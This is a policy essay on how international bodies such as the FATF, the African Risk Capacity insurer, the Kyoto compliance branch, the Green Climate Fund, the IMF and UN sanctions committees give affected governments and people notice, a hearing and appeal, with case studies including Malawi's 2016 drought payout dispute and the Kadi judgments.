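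The FATF's announcement and its written procedures differ on how to treat the least developed countries, a UN category. In announcing the criteria, FATF (2024) said that such a country would not get priority unless the FATF agreed that it posed a significant risk. It expected the reforms to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists in the coming round. Under the procedures, however, a least developed country above the $10 billion threshold goes into the pool unless the review group reaches consensus that it does *not* pose a significant risk. Consensus is hard to reach, and if governments disagreed, the announced rule would keep the country out of active review, while the written rule would keep it in.

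The observation period generally lasts 12 months, or two years for a least developed country. A regional team of experts, called a Joint Group, then reviews the country's progress. A country that has fully or largely dealt with the most important problems leaves the process without appearing on a list. Otherwise the Joint Group consults the country and draws up an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF asks for a high-level political commitment to it. The country goes on the grey list once it has agreed to the plan and the plenary has adopted it.

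Bolivia made that commitment in June 2025. The FATF publishes the items still open in Bolivia's plan, which include supervising estate agents and lawyers according to risk, and punishing companies that break the rules on disclosing their real owners. A Bolivian official can see from these what to do next. Another item is to increase investigations and prosecutions "in line with the country's risks", but the official can only guess how many would be enough.

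If a country refuses to commit itself or falls too far behind, the FATF can call on its members to have their banks apply enhanced due diligence, meaning closer checks on customers and transactions. If the country still doesn't act, the FATF can call for countermeasures. In October 2026 it put Vietnam on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

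To get off the list, a country has to complete its plan and then host a visit by at least five members of the review team, who check that the reforms are in place and likely to last. At its June 2026 plenary, the FATF removed Algeria and Namibia after such visits and added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina (FATF, 2026). Monaco had been on the list since June 2024. On 14 October 2026, NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026) reported that the country had substantially completed its plan and was waiting for a decision. The FATF removed it on 30 October.

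### Where the country can answer

A country has several chances to put its case:

- It meets the assessors face to face while they are drafting the evaluation, and it makes a short opening statement at the plenary.
- Within a month of the plenary, a country that meets the tests should meet the assessors again, together with members of the Joint Group that will monitor it.
- A government that nominates a country for review must give written reasons and supporting material. If the nominator comes from outside the country's regional body, the review group's chairs must inform the country, so that it can explain itself if it has a representative in the group.
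- After the observation period, the country reports on its progress and takes part in drawing up the action plan.
- If the Joint Group can't agree on a point, the country can submit written comments for the full review group's discussion.

The case stays within the FATF and its partner bodies throughout these steps. A disputed point goes from the Joint Group to the review group and then to the plenary, where the process ends. The plenary can change the substance of an evaluation, so its review is fairly deep on paper. But it spends three to four hours on an average country and concentrates on the main issues. Most of the countries on the June grey list also have no seat of their own in the plenary.

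The decision rules also favour the status quo. If a Joint Group agrees unanimously that a country should come off the list, only a consensus in the review group or the plenary can change that proposal. If the Joint Group is divided and the disagreement continues up to the plenary, the country stays on the list. In principle, a single hostile government in the relevant Joint Group could therefore delay a removal. The same rule can also protect a country, because the FATF needs consensus to adopt a public statement about it.

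Still, a government that goes through this process knows its grades and the thresholds at least a year before it appears on the grey list. Countries that the OECD's experts classify for export credit get no comparable notice.

### What follows from a listing

The FATF does not ask banks to apply enhanced due diligence to countries just because they are on the grey list, but regulators often want some reaction. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encourages firms to take grey-listing into account in their risk assessments. It also warns that the FATF has deferred its reports on Haiti and Syria, so its statements on those countries may be out of date. A bank that follows the list mechanically could be acting on old information, and neither government could do much about it.

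The EU goes further by using the FATF's lists as the starting point for the European Commission's own list of high-risk countries. Every bank in the EU has a legal duty to apply enhanced due diligence to dealings with countries on the Commission's list. A grey-listed country can therefore face these checks even though it has promised to reform. The checks can continue for months after the FATF removes the country from its list, because taking it off the EU list requires a separate legal act.

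The Commission can also list countries based on its own assessment. In 2019 it proposed a list of 23 jurisdictions, including Saudi Arabia and four US territories, and the EU's member governments unanimously rejected it. They objected that the process had not been transparent and had not respected the countries' right to be heard. Saudi Arabia and the United States had both protested, so fair procedure was probably not the governments' only concern, but the lack of a hearing gave them a principled reason to refuse.

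Being listed appears to be expensive for a country. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. An earlier paper by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, based on data on international bank transfers, found that grey-listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from abroad, with no clear change in the number they sent.

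The first estimate is very large and calls for some caution. Countries are often politically unstable or short of money when they are listed, and investors may be leaving for those reasons. Some of the lost money may have been illicit, in which case its departure is what the FATF wanted. But even a quarter of the effect estimated in the IMF paper would be nearly 2% of GDP, which is reason enough to give countries a hearing before the FATF publishes the list.

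### The US foreign aid terminations

The American aid cuts of 2025 took effect before the government had set standards for reviewing the aid, and it never set any. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of all US foreign development aid and a 90-day pause in spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Assistance Review* (2025). Four days later, the State Department sent its posts a cable promising standards for the review within 30 days, according to Bureaucracy Times' *State Promised Aid Review Standards in 30 Days. GAO Found None* (2026).

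In March the administration announced the end of about 83% of awards from USAID, the main US aid agency (Kenny and Collinson 2026, *U.S. Foreign Assistance*). At the end of that month it told Congress that the review was complete. In April, with most of the awards already ended, it extended the review by another 30 days (Miolene 2025, *Trump administration extends foreign aid review for another 30 days*).

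GAO's *Foreign Assistance*, published on 30 September 2026, counts about 6,780 terminations among USAID's 7,510 awards by March 2026, or 90%. The government had committed $79.1 billion to those awards since they began, much of it in earlier years, so this sum is not a saving. The State Department, which took over what was left, could not show the auditors any guidance with standards for its decisions. According to Bureaucracy Times' account of the full report, the department eventually produced a chart showing which officials must review a contract, but not how they should decide. Its database listed more than 4,000 of about 10,000 grants as both active and terminated, so the department would struggle to give even the effective date in a notice.

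GAO did not judge whether any particular termination was wrong, and some may well have been justified. It was concerned that officials without standards would make inconsistent decisions. Legis1's *State Department Lacks Data On Decision Process For USAID Programs* (2026) lists legal disputes and reversed terminations as other likely results. The State Department agreed with GAO's recommendations but set no deadline for the guidance, and GAO's *International Affairs* page still lists that recommendation as open. The same page shows a similar gap at the US Treasury. In November 2026, GAO recommended that the Treasury write down specific criteria for judging whether a development bank's project would seriously injure American producers.

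No public evidence shows that a score or an AI system made the termination decisions. In February 2025 Pete Marocco, a senior official in charge of the cuts, told a federal court under oath that USAID had carried out a "rigorous multi-level review process" that began with spreadsheets. His account describes officials working through lists, but it doesn't rule out that somebody scored the awards during the review. USAID later gave GAO no evidence of the review it claimed to have documented.

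Several cases over the closure of USAID were still unresolved in August 2026, according to Kenny and Collinson. In one suit against the mass terminations, a federal judge in Washington dismissed three claims and let 15 go ahead, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid*. In a related dispute, the Supreme Court allowed the administration in September 2025 to withhold about $4 billion. These cases mostly concern parties that had grants, contracts or jobs. A health ministry whose clinics depended on one of those grants usually has no contract to sue on, so notice and a chance to reply might be the only protection it could get.

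### What an institution can keep secret

One good argument for secrecy is that a government that knows the rule may improve the measurement without improving anything else, as in the debt example, where paying $24 million a year early would lower the risk rating. Similarly, if the FATF told Bolivia exactly how many prosecutions it wanted, prosecutors might bring weak cases to reach the number. The risk of gaming justifies leaving some factors to judgment, but it is a poor reason to hide a threshold that already exists, since it will probably still become known to governments with friends inside the institution, but not to others. It is better to check for gaming. The FATF generally counts only laws in force by the deadline, and it visits countries to test whether the reforms will last.

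Protecting intelligence sources is a stronger reason to withhold details. If the evidence comes from an informant in a ministry, a detailed notice could get that person killed. The institution can still disclose the allegation in general terms and let an independent examiner with security clearance see the rest. The examiner can check whether the source is reliable and whether the evidence supports the decision. This safeguard is useful but incomplete, because the examiner can't ask the government about a detail that only the government could explain. People on sanctions lists face the same problem when states withhold the evidence against them.

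A government that first sees its rating on publication day can correct it only after investors have reacted. The institution could instead send the finance ministry a draft two or three weeks ahead, then publish the final rating with the reasons and any correction. The draft should be confidential, because a leak can raise the country's borrowing costs before anyone has corrected the rating. A ministry might leak the draft itself, but it would have little to gain if the rating was bad.

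Internal debate can also stay private without depriving the government of much information. The OECD's risk experts could give each country its own model result, the data behind it and a short statement of why they changed the result, without revealing who argued for what.

### When notice can come only afterwards

Some decisions would fail if the target had any warning. A person who knew an asset freeze was coming could move the money first, and a government could do the same with the reserves it keeps abroad. Notice of a freeze therefore has to come after it takes effect, but it can follow within hours and should contain everything an earlier notice would have. The deadline for a first re-examination should also be short, because the harm has already begun.

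The need for surprise ends once the money is frozen, so it can't justify keeping the money frozen for years without a hearing. A designer can make the first freeze temporary and require a new decision, after the target has replied, to continue it.

A donor rarely needs to end aid without warning, because it still holds the money it hasn't paid out. If it suspects theft, it can suspend payments and hear from the recipient government before making the cut permanent. The United States could have used its aid pause of January 2025 this way, since 90 days would have been enough to send notices and read the replies, although the pause itself did harm by stopping work.

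Making emergency payouts without prior notice or a hearing is harmless. When CERF released money for Cuba within four minutes, a hearing would have helped no one, and the explanation could wait. But a government that narrowly missed a payout should be told the measurement and the threshold within days, while it can still ask for help elsewhere.

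## Appeals that governments can bring inside an organisation

When Malawi's harvest failed in 2016, its drought insurance at first paid nothing. The insurer's model estimated that 20,594 people were affected, and the policy paid out only if the number exceeded 1.39 million. The government, working with UN agencies and charities, had counted 6.5 million people who needed food aid. It disputed the result and eventually received about $8.1 million, even though the insurer had no set procedure for challenges. Some organisations have such a procedure, but a formal right of appeal can achieve less than Malawi did without one.

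### Malawi's drought policy

The insurer was African Risk Capacity (ARC), an African Union agency with an insurance company attached. Britain and Germany were its main financial backers. ARC calculates payouts with Africa RiskView, a model that uses fixed formulas, not machine learning. The model compares satellite estimates of rainfall with the water a chosen crop needs as it grows. Where the crop got too little water, the model uses figures on the local population's vulnerability to estimate how many people the drought affects and what it would cost to help them.

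Reeves (2017), in *The wrong model for resilience*, a report for the charity ActionAid, gives the terms of Malawi's policy. A payout was due once the modelled cost of helping people passed $58.58 million, and it could reach $30 million. The dispute then went like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Malawi buys cover for the 2015/16 season for $4.7 million |
| April 2016 | The president declares a state of emergency |
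| May 2016 | The national assessment finds 6.5 million people in need; the lack of a payout becomes a public issue |
| July 2016 | The government puts the cost of the response at $395 million, of which $304 million is missing |
| September 2016 | The finance minister tells a newspaper that ARC has agreed to pay $4 million |
| 14 November 2016 | ARC announces a payout of about $8.1 million |
| January 2017 | The money arrives |

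The error was in the type of maize the model assumed. ARC and the government had set it up for varieties that take 120–140 days to mature. ARC and researchers from a university in Lilongwe then surveyed households and found that many farmers had switched to maize that matures in 90 days. According to Reeves, this made up 60% of the maize planted. A shorter season leaves less time for later rain to make up for a dry spell. When the model was changed to use the 90-day maize, its estimate of the number of people affected rose to about 2 million.

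African Risk Capacity (2016) maintained that the model itself had performed as expected. The satellite data matched rainfall measured on the ground, so ARC blamed the crop assumption and issued an amended policy. Reeves accepts that the assumption about maize mattered most but also blames the model. The model compared rainfall with the median of the last five seasons, most of which had been dry, so only two districts counted as unusually dry. It also ignored the rise in food prices after a bad harvest, which hurts people who never planted maize.

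One input did reverse the decision, as ARC says, but even the corrected model counted 4.5 million fewer people than the national assessment. Part of that gap is deliberate, because the model is designed to count only people affected by that season's drought, while the assessment also includes people who were hungry for other reasons. The five-season benchmark is harder to defend, because a run of dry years makes the next dry year look normal.

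According to Reeves, an earlier ARC analysis had also assumed the faster maize and found that the number rose too little to trigger a payout. Two versions of the same correction therefore produced opposite results. In May 2017, six months after the announcement, Reeves could still find no detailed public analysis that might explain the difference.

### Why the challenge succeeded, and what the delay cost

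Accounts differ on how the government won. A senior official told Reeves that ARC's secretariat had refused to review the decision, so the government took its case to the ARC board. The minister's talk of $4 million suggests that the two sides were bargaining. ARC denied any negotiation and said the two sides had simply agreed to change the crop. Reeves also heard that the World Bank had pressed for a payment to protect the reputation of climate insurance.

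Neither account is neutral, since ActionAid wanted donors to stop promoting this kind of insurance and ARC had a product to defend. I think pressure from the press and campaigners got ARC to hear the case, and the maize gave it a respectable reason to pay. The government had its own count, backed by the UN, which made the model's figure look absurd. But if the complaint had been only that the model missed a drought, ARC could easily have dismissed it as basis risk, which every buyer of such insurance accepts. The point about the maize was specific, and anyone could check it by visiting farms. A local university had people who could do so.

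The payout came about eight months late, which took away much of its value. Malawi's plan assumed the money would arrive in May 2016, so that food distribution could start by August. Maize prices were already more than 60% above their three-year average in May, and the World Food Programme wanted stocks in place before the November rains made many roads impassable. Reeves argues that Malawi effectively made a loss, because late aid costs much more than early aid. That is hard to verify, and Malawi received $3.4 million more than it paid. But the $8.1 million payout was only 2% of the estimated cost of the response, and Malawi did not renew its policy for the next season.

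In early November 2016 the German government insisted, reasonably, that the case must not set a precedent for negotiating payouts after a country had failed to meet the agreed conditions. If governments can reopen the terms after a bad season, they will look for errors that cost them money and not mention those that favour them. The other members of the pool would pay for this through their premiums.

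A fixed procedure for challenges would meet this concern better than a ban on them. It could define in advance which facts are open to correction and let the insurer correct errors in either direction. Checking the inputs before each season would be better still. A survey of what farmers were planting in 2015 would have cost far less than the dispute.

### Croatia's appeal under the Kyoto Protocol

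The Kyoto Protocol capped the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries for 2008–2012. Its enforcement branch, a group of experts, ruled on whether countries were following the rules and could suspend a country from emissions trading. The branch applied legal rules to national emissions figures and did not use a predictive model.

Croatia's dispute was over the 1990 emissions figure used to set its cap under the Kyoto Protocol. In 1990 Croatia was part of Yugoslavia and got much of its electricity from power plants in other republics. In 2006, governments meeting under the UN climate convention, the Protocol's parent treaty, allowed Croatia to add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 figure of 31.7 million. The enforcement branch held that this decision did not apply to the Protocol. In November 2009 it found Croatia in breach and suspended it from emissions trading.

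The ruling determined whether Croatia's emissions allowance would stay at 148.8 million tonnes or rise by about 16.6 million tonnes. Croatia's target was 95% of its 1990 emissions over five years, so adding 3.5 million tonnes to the 1990 figure would raise the allowance by 3.5 × 5 × 0.95 million tonnes.

UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010) reproduces Croatia's case, which arrived one day before the 45-day deadline. Croatia argued that six other countries, including Poland and Iceland, had received similar flexibility and had used it under the Protocol without objection. The enforcement branch had replied that securing equal treatment was outside its mandate.

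The Kyoto Protocol's rules allowed an appeal only if a country believed it had been denied due process. In *Procedural requirements and the scope and content of applicable law* (2011), the UNFCCC secretariat concluded that there appeared to be no right to appeal the substance of a ruling, which was what most of Croatia's arguments were about. The appeal went to the yearly conference of the Protocol's governments, which could set a ruling aside by a three-quarters majority but then had to send the case back to the same enforcement branch. The secretariat saw good reason for this, since it kept politicians from deciding technical questions. But it also meant that no independent body could correct the experts if they were wrong.

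The conference also only had to "consider" the appeal at its next session, and the ruling stood in the meantime. In December 2010 it ran out of time and postponed the case for a year. Croatia withdrew its appeal in August 2011, in a letter that gives no reason (UNFCCC, *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision*, 2011). Croatia then accepted the lower figure and got its trading rights back on 8 February 2012 (UNFCCC, *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X*, 2012), more than 26 months after the ruling.

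UN employees have a stronger right of appeal than Croatia had. In employment disputes, the UN Appeals Tribunal can reverse or change a judgment itself and can admit new evidence.

### Refused projects at the Green Climate Fund

The Green Climate Fund pays for climate projects in developing countries, and its Board votes on the proposals. A country whose project the Board refuses can ask the Fund's Independent Redress Mechanism to examine the refusal. Under the Fund's *Procedures and Guidelines of the Independent Redress Mechanism* (2021), the country must show that the refusal was based on the Fund's failure to follow its own policies or procedures. It can't challenge a refusal made because the Fund lacked money, which is a large exception for a fund with limited resources.

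The country has 60 days to file. The redress body then has:

- 5 days to acknowledge the request;
- 30 days to decide whether it is eligible;
- 90 days to look for a solution with the people involved;
- 60 days, if that fails, to investigate and report to the Board.

The process can take up to 185 days from filing to report. The Board then has no deadline and may refuse to reconsider. Because the redress body can only make recommendations, a country may prove that the Fund broke its own rules and still receive no remedy.

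The redress body also handles complaints from people harmed by projects, and campaigners have run into the same limit there. Accountability Counsel's *Joint Comments on the Draft Guidelines to facilitate Board consideration* (2021) argued that the redress body can't deliver redress alone. GCF Watch's *B.44 Overarching Intervention on the Reports of the IUs* (2026) was still urging the Board not to play down the findings in one such case.

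### Unequal treatment at the IMF

The IMF regularly examines the economies of all its members and advises them, a process it calls surveillance. Some governments have long suspected that it is gentler with powerful countries. An outside study in 2014 found little evidence of systematic bias but confirmed that the suspicion was widespread. The IMF's *Evenhandedness of Fund Surveillance* (2016) therefore proposed a way for members to complain, based on the principle that the IMF should treat members in similar circumstances alike.

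At the IMF, a government has to raise its concern through one of the Executive Directors on the board, who submits it in writing with a copy to the whole board. A committee of IMF staff then compares the country with others like it. If the complaint names only one other country, the committee adds more so that it doesn't mistake a single odd case for a pattern. The committee looks at the advice, its tone and what went into them, such as the size and experience of the country team. Members step aside if the case concerns their own department or home country, and an outside expert may join the committee.

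The remedy is weak. The committee reports to management, which may change how the IMF works in future, but the IMF won't revise the report that prompted the complaint. Staff wanted to avoid endless revisions and protect frank advice, which is a fair reason when the complaint is about tone but much less convincing when an error in the report could raise a country's borrowing costs. The mechanism also excludes lending, so it presumably would not cover a debt rating that staff prepared only for a loan.

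The IMF's board broadly supported the plan for a complaints mechanism, but a number of Directors thought it so burdensome that it could discourage governments from reporting, according to *The Acting Chair's Summing Up* (IMF, 2016). Many wanted outside experts to play a larger part, and many wanted the mechanism to cover lending as well. Management's yearly reports on the complaints would not be published at first. The board planned to evaluate the mechanism thoroughly at the next full review of surveillance, but its published summary in the IMF's *2021 Comprehensive Surveillance Review* (2021) mentions only evenhandedness, not the mechanism.

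| | Kyoto Protocol | Green Climate Fund | IMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Denial of due process | The Fund broke its own rules | Unequal treatment in surveillance |
| Deadline to file | 45 days | 60 days | None stated |
| Who examines the case | Conference of governments | Independent Redress Mechanism | Committee of IMF staff |
| Who decides | The same conference, by three-quarters majority | The Board that refused the project | IMF management |
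| Best possible result | New decision by the same experts | The Board funds the project | Better practice in future |
| Public record of use | Croatia's appeal, the first, withdrawn after 19 months | Redress body publishes its rulings on eligibility | General updates only |

### What it means when few governments appeal

An organisation may receive hardly any appeals even when some governments are dissatisfied. In a survey for the IMF's 2014 review, about 20% of country authorities felt that they were not treated evenhandedly compared with advanced economies. If far fewer ever complain, satisfaction can't fully explain the lack of appeals.

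Fear may also keep governments from appealing. A finance ministry that will need a loan next year may not want its complaint to go before the whole IMF board, where its creditors are represented. A senior Malawian official told Reeves that donors held great power over the government's policies and budget. The Green Climate Fund has a section on retaliation in its rules for affected people who complain but not in its rules for countries, perhaps because it assumed that governments can protect themselves.

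Or governments may have decided that an appeal isn't worth the trouble. If Croatia had won, the same experts would have decided its case again. At the IMF, a successful appeal doesn't change this year's report. With so little to gain, officials are better off spending their time on next year's data.

States are also reluctant to use legal procedures against each other. They rarely report one another under environmental treaties, which *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* attributes partly to states' attitudes and partly to the design of the procedures. Both factors probably affect government appeals inside an organisation too, although appealing against a ruling on your own country is less hostile than accusing another.

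To find out which explanation applies, an organisation could have an outsider ask governments, in confidence, why they did not appeal bad decisions. It could also count informal complaints. If ministers often phone the president to complain but never file an appeal, they are not satisfied and evidently think a phone call works better.

### Who may appeal, and who should decide

The affected state should be able to appeal a decision, and so should any other state whose result would change because of it. In rankings and under fixed budgets, one country's gain can be another's loss, as happened to Jordan in the Doing Business ranking.

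It is harder to decide what to do if a government refuses to appeal, perhaps to hide a bad harvest before an election or to avoid offending a donor. The people who go hungry then have no say. At the Independent Redress Mechanism, people can complain about harm from a project, but only a country can contest a project's rejection, so a village that would have gained from a rejected flood barrier depends on its government to appeal. Carbon Market Watch (2010) criticised draft appeal rules for a carbon-offset scheme under the Kyoto Protocol for similarly excluding affected people who were not taking part in the project.

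Giving everyone a full right of appeal would go too far, because opposition parties could use it to fight the government abroad. A reasonable compromise is to let affected people report a factual error and require the organisation to check it. The government could comment on the check but not block it, and could still turn down any money that resulted. In Malawi, a farmers' association could have reported the change in maize this way without waiting for the ministry.

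Complaints about harm from a project should be handled separately from appeals, because they need different evidence and remedies. The UN body that supervises carbon trading under the Paris Agreement has one process for appeals against its decisions and an independent one for grievances, according to a UNFCCC paper.

The organisations above leave the final decision to politicians, managers or the Board that made the original decision. I would give errors of fact to a small outside panel and require the organisation to recalculate with the corrected figure. Where an agreed formula sets the amount, the panel would decide only the disputed fact, such as whether farmers grew 90-day maize. Where funding is discretionary, the Board could still refuse a project for a different reason, as long as it put that reason in writing. These limits address the objection donors may raise that outsiders would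 be spending their money.

Poor countries also need help to use an appeal. Malawi's experts had repeatedly asked for more training to understand the model, and they needed a university and a household survey to prove their point. The organisation should pay for an independent analyst chosen by the government, and give that analyst the model and the data. It could recover the cost if the appeal proved frivolous. Translation is a smaller obstacle. The Green Climate Fund accepts requests in any of the UN's six official languages, but the country has to supply an English translation.

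### How deeply the reviewer should look

An appeal limited to procedure would not have helped Malawi, because the error was in the model's assumption about the crop. A test of whether ARC had acted reasonably might not have helped either, since ARC said that data on the new maize had not been available when it set up the model. The reviewer must be able to check whether a figure is correct, even if the organisation had a good excuse for getting it wrong. A proposal for the Paris carbon-trading body, summarised in a UNFCCC paper, would let a country or company appeal over an error about a material fact, even if the body could not have known that fact when it decided.

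Reviewers should be more cautious about overruling the model's design. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether to compare this year's rain with the last five seasons or the last ten, and a panel that always imposed its own preference would be redoing the modellers' work. The panel should intervene if the choice defeats the stated purpose. Malawi, for example, had bought cover for a drought of the kind expected once in five years, so it did not get what it paid for if the benchmark made payouts much rarer than that.

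When a government appeals against an official's override, the reviewer usually can't say what the right debt rating is, but can check whether the official's reasons are true and whether staff treated similar countries the same way. The IMF's method of adding comparison countries would work well here.

### Pausing the decision while the appeal runs

Under the Kyoto rules, the decision always stood during the appeal. Pausing it every time would be just as crude, because governments would appeal to gain time. A reviewer could weigh the harms instead, and pause the decision if:

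chance that the appeal succeeds × harm from enforcing a wrong decision > chance that it fails × harm from delaying a right one

Suppose a new score would end a country's grants for clinics, and the reviewer gives the country's appeal a 30% chance of succeeding. Enforcing a wrong decision would do 50 units of harm, and delaying a right one would do 10. The expected harm is 15 units from enforcing the decision now and 7 from delaying it, so it should wait even though the appeal will probably fail. In a real case these numbers would be guesses, but the reviewer has to make them anyway, and writing them down lets others dispute them.

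Often only the disputed part of a decision needs to wait for the appeal. Nobody disputed that Croatia was entitled to at least the 148.8 million tonnes the reviewers had calculated. The enforcement branch could have let it trade on that figure during the appeal and held back only the disputed 16.6 million tonnes. That would have protected other countries from excess permits without taking away Croatia's trading rights for over two years. It would have required a provision in the rules and an assurance to Croatia that using the lower figure did not mean accepting it.

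If the organisation has refused money, pausing the decision doesn't help the country, which needs an advance. Reeves argues that schemes like ARC's need a reserve for droughts that the model clearly misses, with a procedure for reviewing refusals. Insurers usually dislike such arrangements because a fixed index stops buyers from influencing their own payouts. A government can't cause a drought, but it can exaggerate hunger, so the reserve should pay only when an assessment with independent participation contradicts the model by a wide margin. In Malawi, the figures from the model and the assessment differed by a factor of more than 300.

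Deadlines should depend on when the money would stop being useful. If Malawi had filed under the Green Climate Fund's timetable on 1 May 2016, the report could have arrived as late as 2 November, when the rains were due. That timetable may suit a project that takes years to build, but a drought appeal needs a first answer within about two weeks and a field check within another four. The government should also have to file quickly, but it can't if it first has to ask for the inputs, so its time limit should start only when it receives a full notice.

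### Which errors need which remedy

Correcting an input changes one fact in the record. Re-running the model shows whether that correction changes the result, and sometimes it doesn't. Changing the model can alter the result for every country that uses it. The figures below show how much the choice matters for an invented insurer that pays when more than 1 million people are affected.

| Country | Original result | After correcting A's crop | After changing the rainfall benchmark for everyone |
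|---|---|---|---|
| A, which appeals | 0.4 million | 1.2 million | 1.4 million |
| B | 0.9 million | 0.9 million | 1.1 million |
| C | 0.3 million | 0.3 million | 0.5 million |
| D | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | 0.9 million |

(The last column includes A's corrected crop.) If A proves that it grows a different crop, correcting the record and re-running the model is enough. A gets its money, and nobody else's result changes. But if A shows that the benchmark is unsound, changing it for A alone would be unfair to B, which missed its payout because of the same flaw and may not have had the staff to find it.

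Country D has already received a payout that it wouldn't get if the benchmark changed for everyone. The insurer shouldn't take it back, because D relied on the agreed rules and has probably spent the money on food. Country B is a harder case, because it also agreed to the old benchmark when it bought its policy. I think the fairest rule for insurance is to correct false facts at once and change methods for everyone from the next season, unless the old method broke a promise in the policy. Under this rule, A could win an argument about the benchmark and get nothing for it this year. The countries in the OECD's risk classification, however, had no part in choosing the method, so if the OECD's experts found a flaw in their country risk model, they should recalculate all the classes immediately.

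A correction for one country should lead to a search for the same error elsewhere. In a closed presentation that Reeves quotes, ARC conceded that "none of these limitations are specific to Malawi". It also asked the World Bank to test the model. *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness Analysis* (Bavandi, 2017) describes the five-day exercise, which covered maize in Malawi, millet in Niger and pasture in Mauritania. For each country, the team varied 15–20 inputs and assumptions one at a time to see how much the estimated losses changed, then varied the most influential ones together. Bavandi recommended extending the work to other countries and giving each a list of the three or four inputs that matter most.

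Such a list would help a government decide which facts to check before buying a policy and where to look first after a refusal. But the test measures only how much the result depends on an input, so somebody still has to visit the farms to check whether the input is true.

Matching errors to remedies gives roughly this scheme:

| Error | Remedy for the country that appeals | What to do about other countries |
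|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated figure | Correct it and re-run the model | Recalculate any ranks or shares that depend on it |
| False assumption about local conditions | Check on the ground, correct and re-run | Check where else the model uses the same assumption |
| Flaw in the shared method | New model version | Apply it to all from the same date |
| No hearing, or a conflict of interest | New decision by different people | Look for other cases if the failure was routine |
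| Override with false or inconsistent reasons | Restore the mechanical rating or decide again | Compare similar overrides |

The Kyoto rules required cases to be sent back to the people who decided them. This is adequate when they overlooked a document, but it is a poor remedy for bias or for a mistake they have already defended. It also wastes time when only a figure is wrong, because the reviewer could correct the figure and have the result the same day.

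Finally, a government may regret the threshold it agreed to but have no error to point to. Jamaica was in roughly that position when Hurricane Beryl did not trigger its catastrophe bond. Rather than appeal, such a government should negotiate different terms when it next buys cover.

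## Review of sanctions, and what courts did where there was none

Officials and diplomats choose the names on the UN, EU and US sanctions lists without using a score or an AI system. A person on a list usually has nothing to bargain with, whereas a government that dislikes its insurance terms can negotiate new ones before the next season. The lists matter to anyone who designs a scoring system because, for years, the people on them had almost no way to have their listing reviewed, and courts had to decide what to do about it.

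The best-documented example is the UN's list of people and groups linked to al-Qaeda and, more recently, to Islamic State (ISIL). A committee with one diplomat from each of the Security Council's 15 members decides by consensus who is on the list. Every UN member must then freeze the assets of those listed and bar them from entering its territory. Any committee member can block a listing, and under the original rules any one of them could also block a removal.

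### The Kadi case

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, who lived in Saudi Arabia, was a founding trustee of the Muwafaq Foundation, a charity. The US Treasury designated him a terrorist on 12 October 2001. The UN committee listed him on 17 October at the request of the United States, and the EU followed on 19 October. The European Court of Justice (2013) gives this chronology in the second of its two judgments in Kadi's favour.

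Kadi sued in the EU courts that December, and the lower court dismissed his case in 2005. It reasoned that the EU had to carry out the Security Council's decision, so judges could test the EU's measure only against *jus cogens*, the few rules of international law that no state may depart from. It found no breach.

The European Court of Justice reversed this on 3 September 2008. Its press release, *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation Freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's* (2008), explains that the EU had never told Kadi the evidence against him and had no procedure for doing so. The Court accepted that the EU couldn't warn or hear Kadi before the freeze, but held that it should have given him the grounds as soon as possible afterwards. It annulled the EU regulation as far as it concerned Kadi and Al Barakaat, a Swedish foundation, but kept the freeze in force for up to three months so that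 the EU could correct the procedure, because a fair procedure might still show that the freeze was justified.

In *Joined Cases C-402/05 P and C-415/05 P* (2008), the European Court of Justice annulled only the EU's measure. It said that EU judges may not review a Security Council resolution at all, and that annulling the EU measure does not affect the resolution's primacy in international law. Kadi therefore stayed on the UN list.

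On 22 October 2008 the European Commission sent Kadi a summary of reasons that the UN committee had just released, and gave him until 10 November to reply. He sent documents showing that authorities in Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had declined to pursue criminal cases against him, and he asked for the evidence. The Commission had received only the summary, so it had no evidence to give him. It relisted him on 28 November and backdated the measure to May 2002. The new regulation entered into force on 3 December, as the three months ran out.

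Kadi sued again and won in the lower court in 2010. The Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed, and the Court dismissed their appeals on 18 July 2013. It went through the allegations one by one:

| Allegation in the UN summary | The Court's finding |
|---|---|
| Kadi directed a foundation that joined al-Qaeda in 2001 | Specific enough, but no evidence; Kadi had documents suggesting that it closed by 1998 |
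| In 1992 he hired a man with links to Osama bin Laden | Might have justified the first listing, but too old on its own to justify keeping him listed in 2008 |
| A militant leader claimed in 1995 that the foundation supported fighters in Bosnia | No way to check whether the statement was accurate |
| People may have planned an attack at a Bosnian bank in which he held shares | Suspicion can be a reason, but nobody had produced evidence for this one |
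| His firms in Albania passed money to extremists | Too vague, with no firms, dates or recipients named |

A single allegation would have been enough to keep Kadi on the list if it had been specific, serious enough and backed by evidence. The EU had the burden of proving it. The Court also corrected the lower court, holding that the EU does not violate a person's rights merely by failing to hand over evidence it never received. But judges must disregard an allegation they can't verify, so a government that proposes a name and withholds its evidence risks losing the case. The Court allowed judges to examine secret evidence themselves and, if necessary, disclose only a summary to the person.

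The 2013 judgment made no difference to Kadi's money, because the UN committee had taken him off its list in October 2012, after a review by its new Ombudsperson, and the EU had followed within days. The Court still considered a ruling worthwhile because it could restore a person's reputation. The United States removed Kadi from its own list in 2014.

### Whether the Court undermined the UN

The Council of the EU argued that the Court was in effect reviewing the Security Council's resolutions. It said that countries belonging to both the EU and the UN would face an impossible choice, and that sanctions would no longer apply uniformly. The Court answered that it had reviewed only an EU measure, which is correct in law but doesn't remove the practical problem. If the EU had unfrozen Kadi's money while he was still on the UN list, its members would have broken their obligations under the UN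 Charter.

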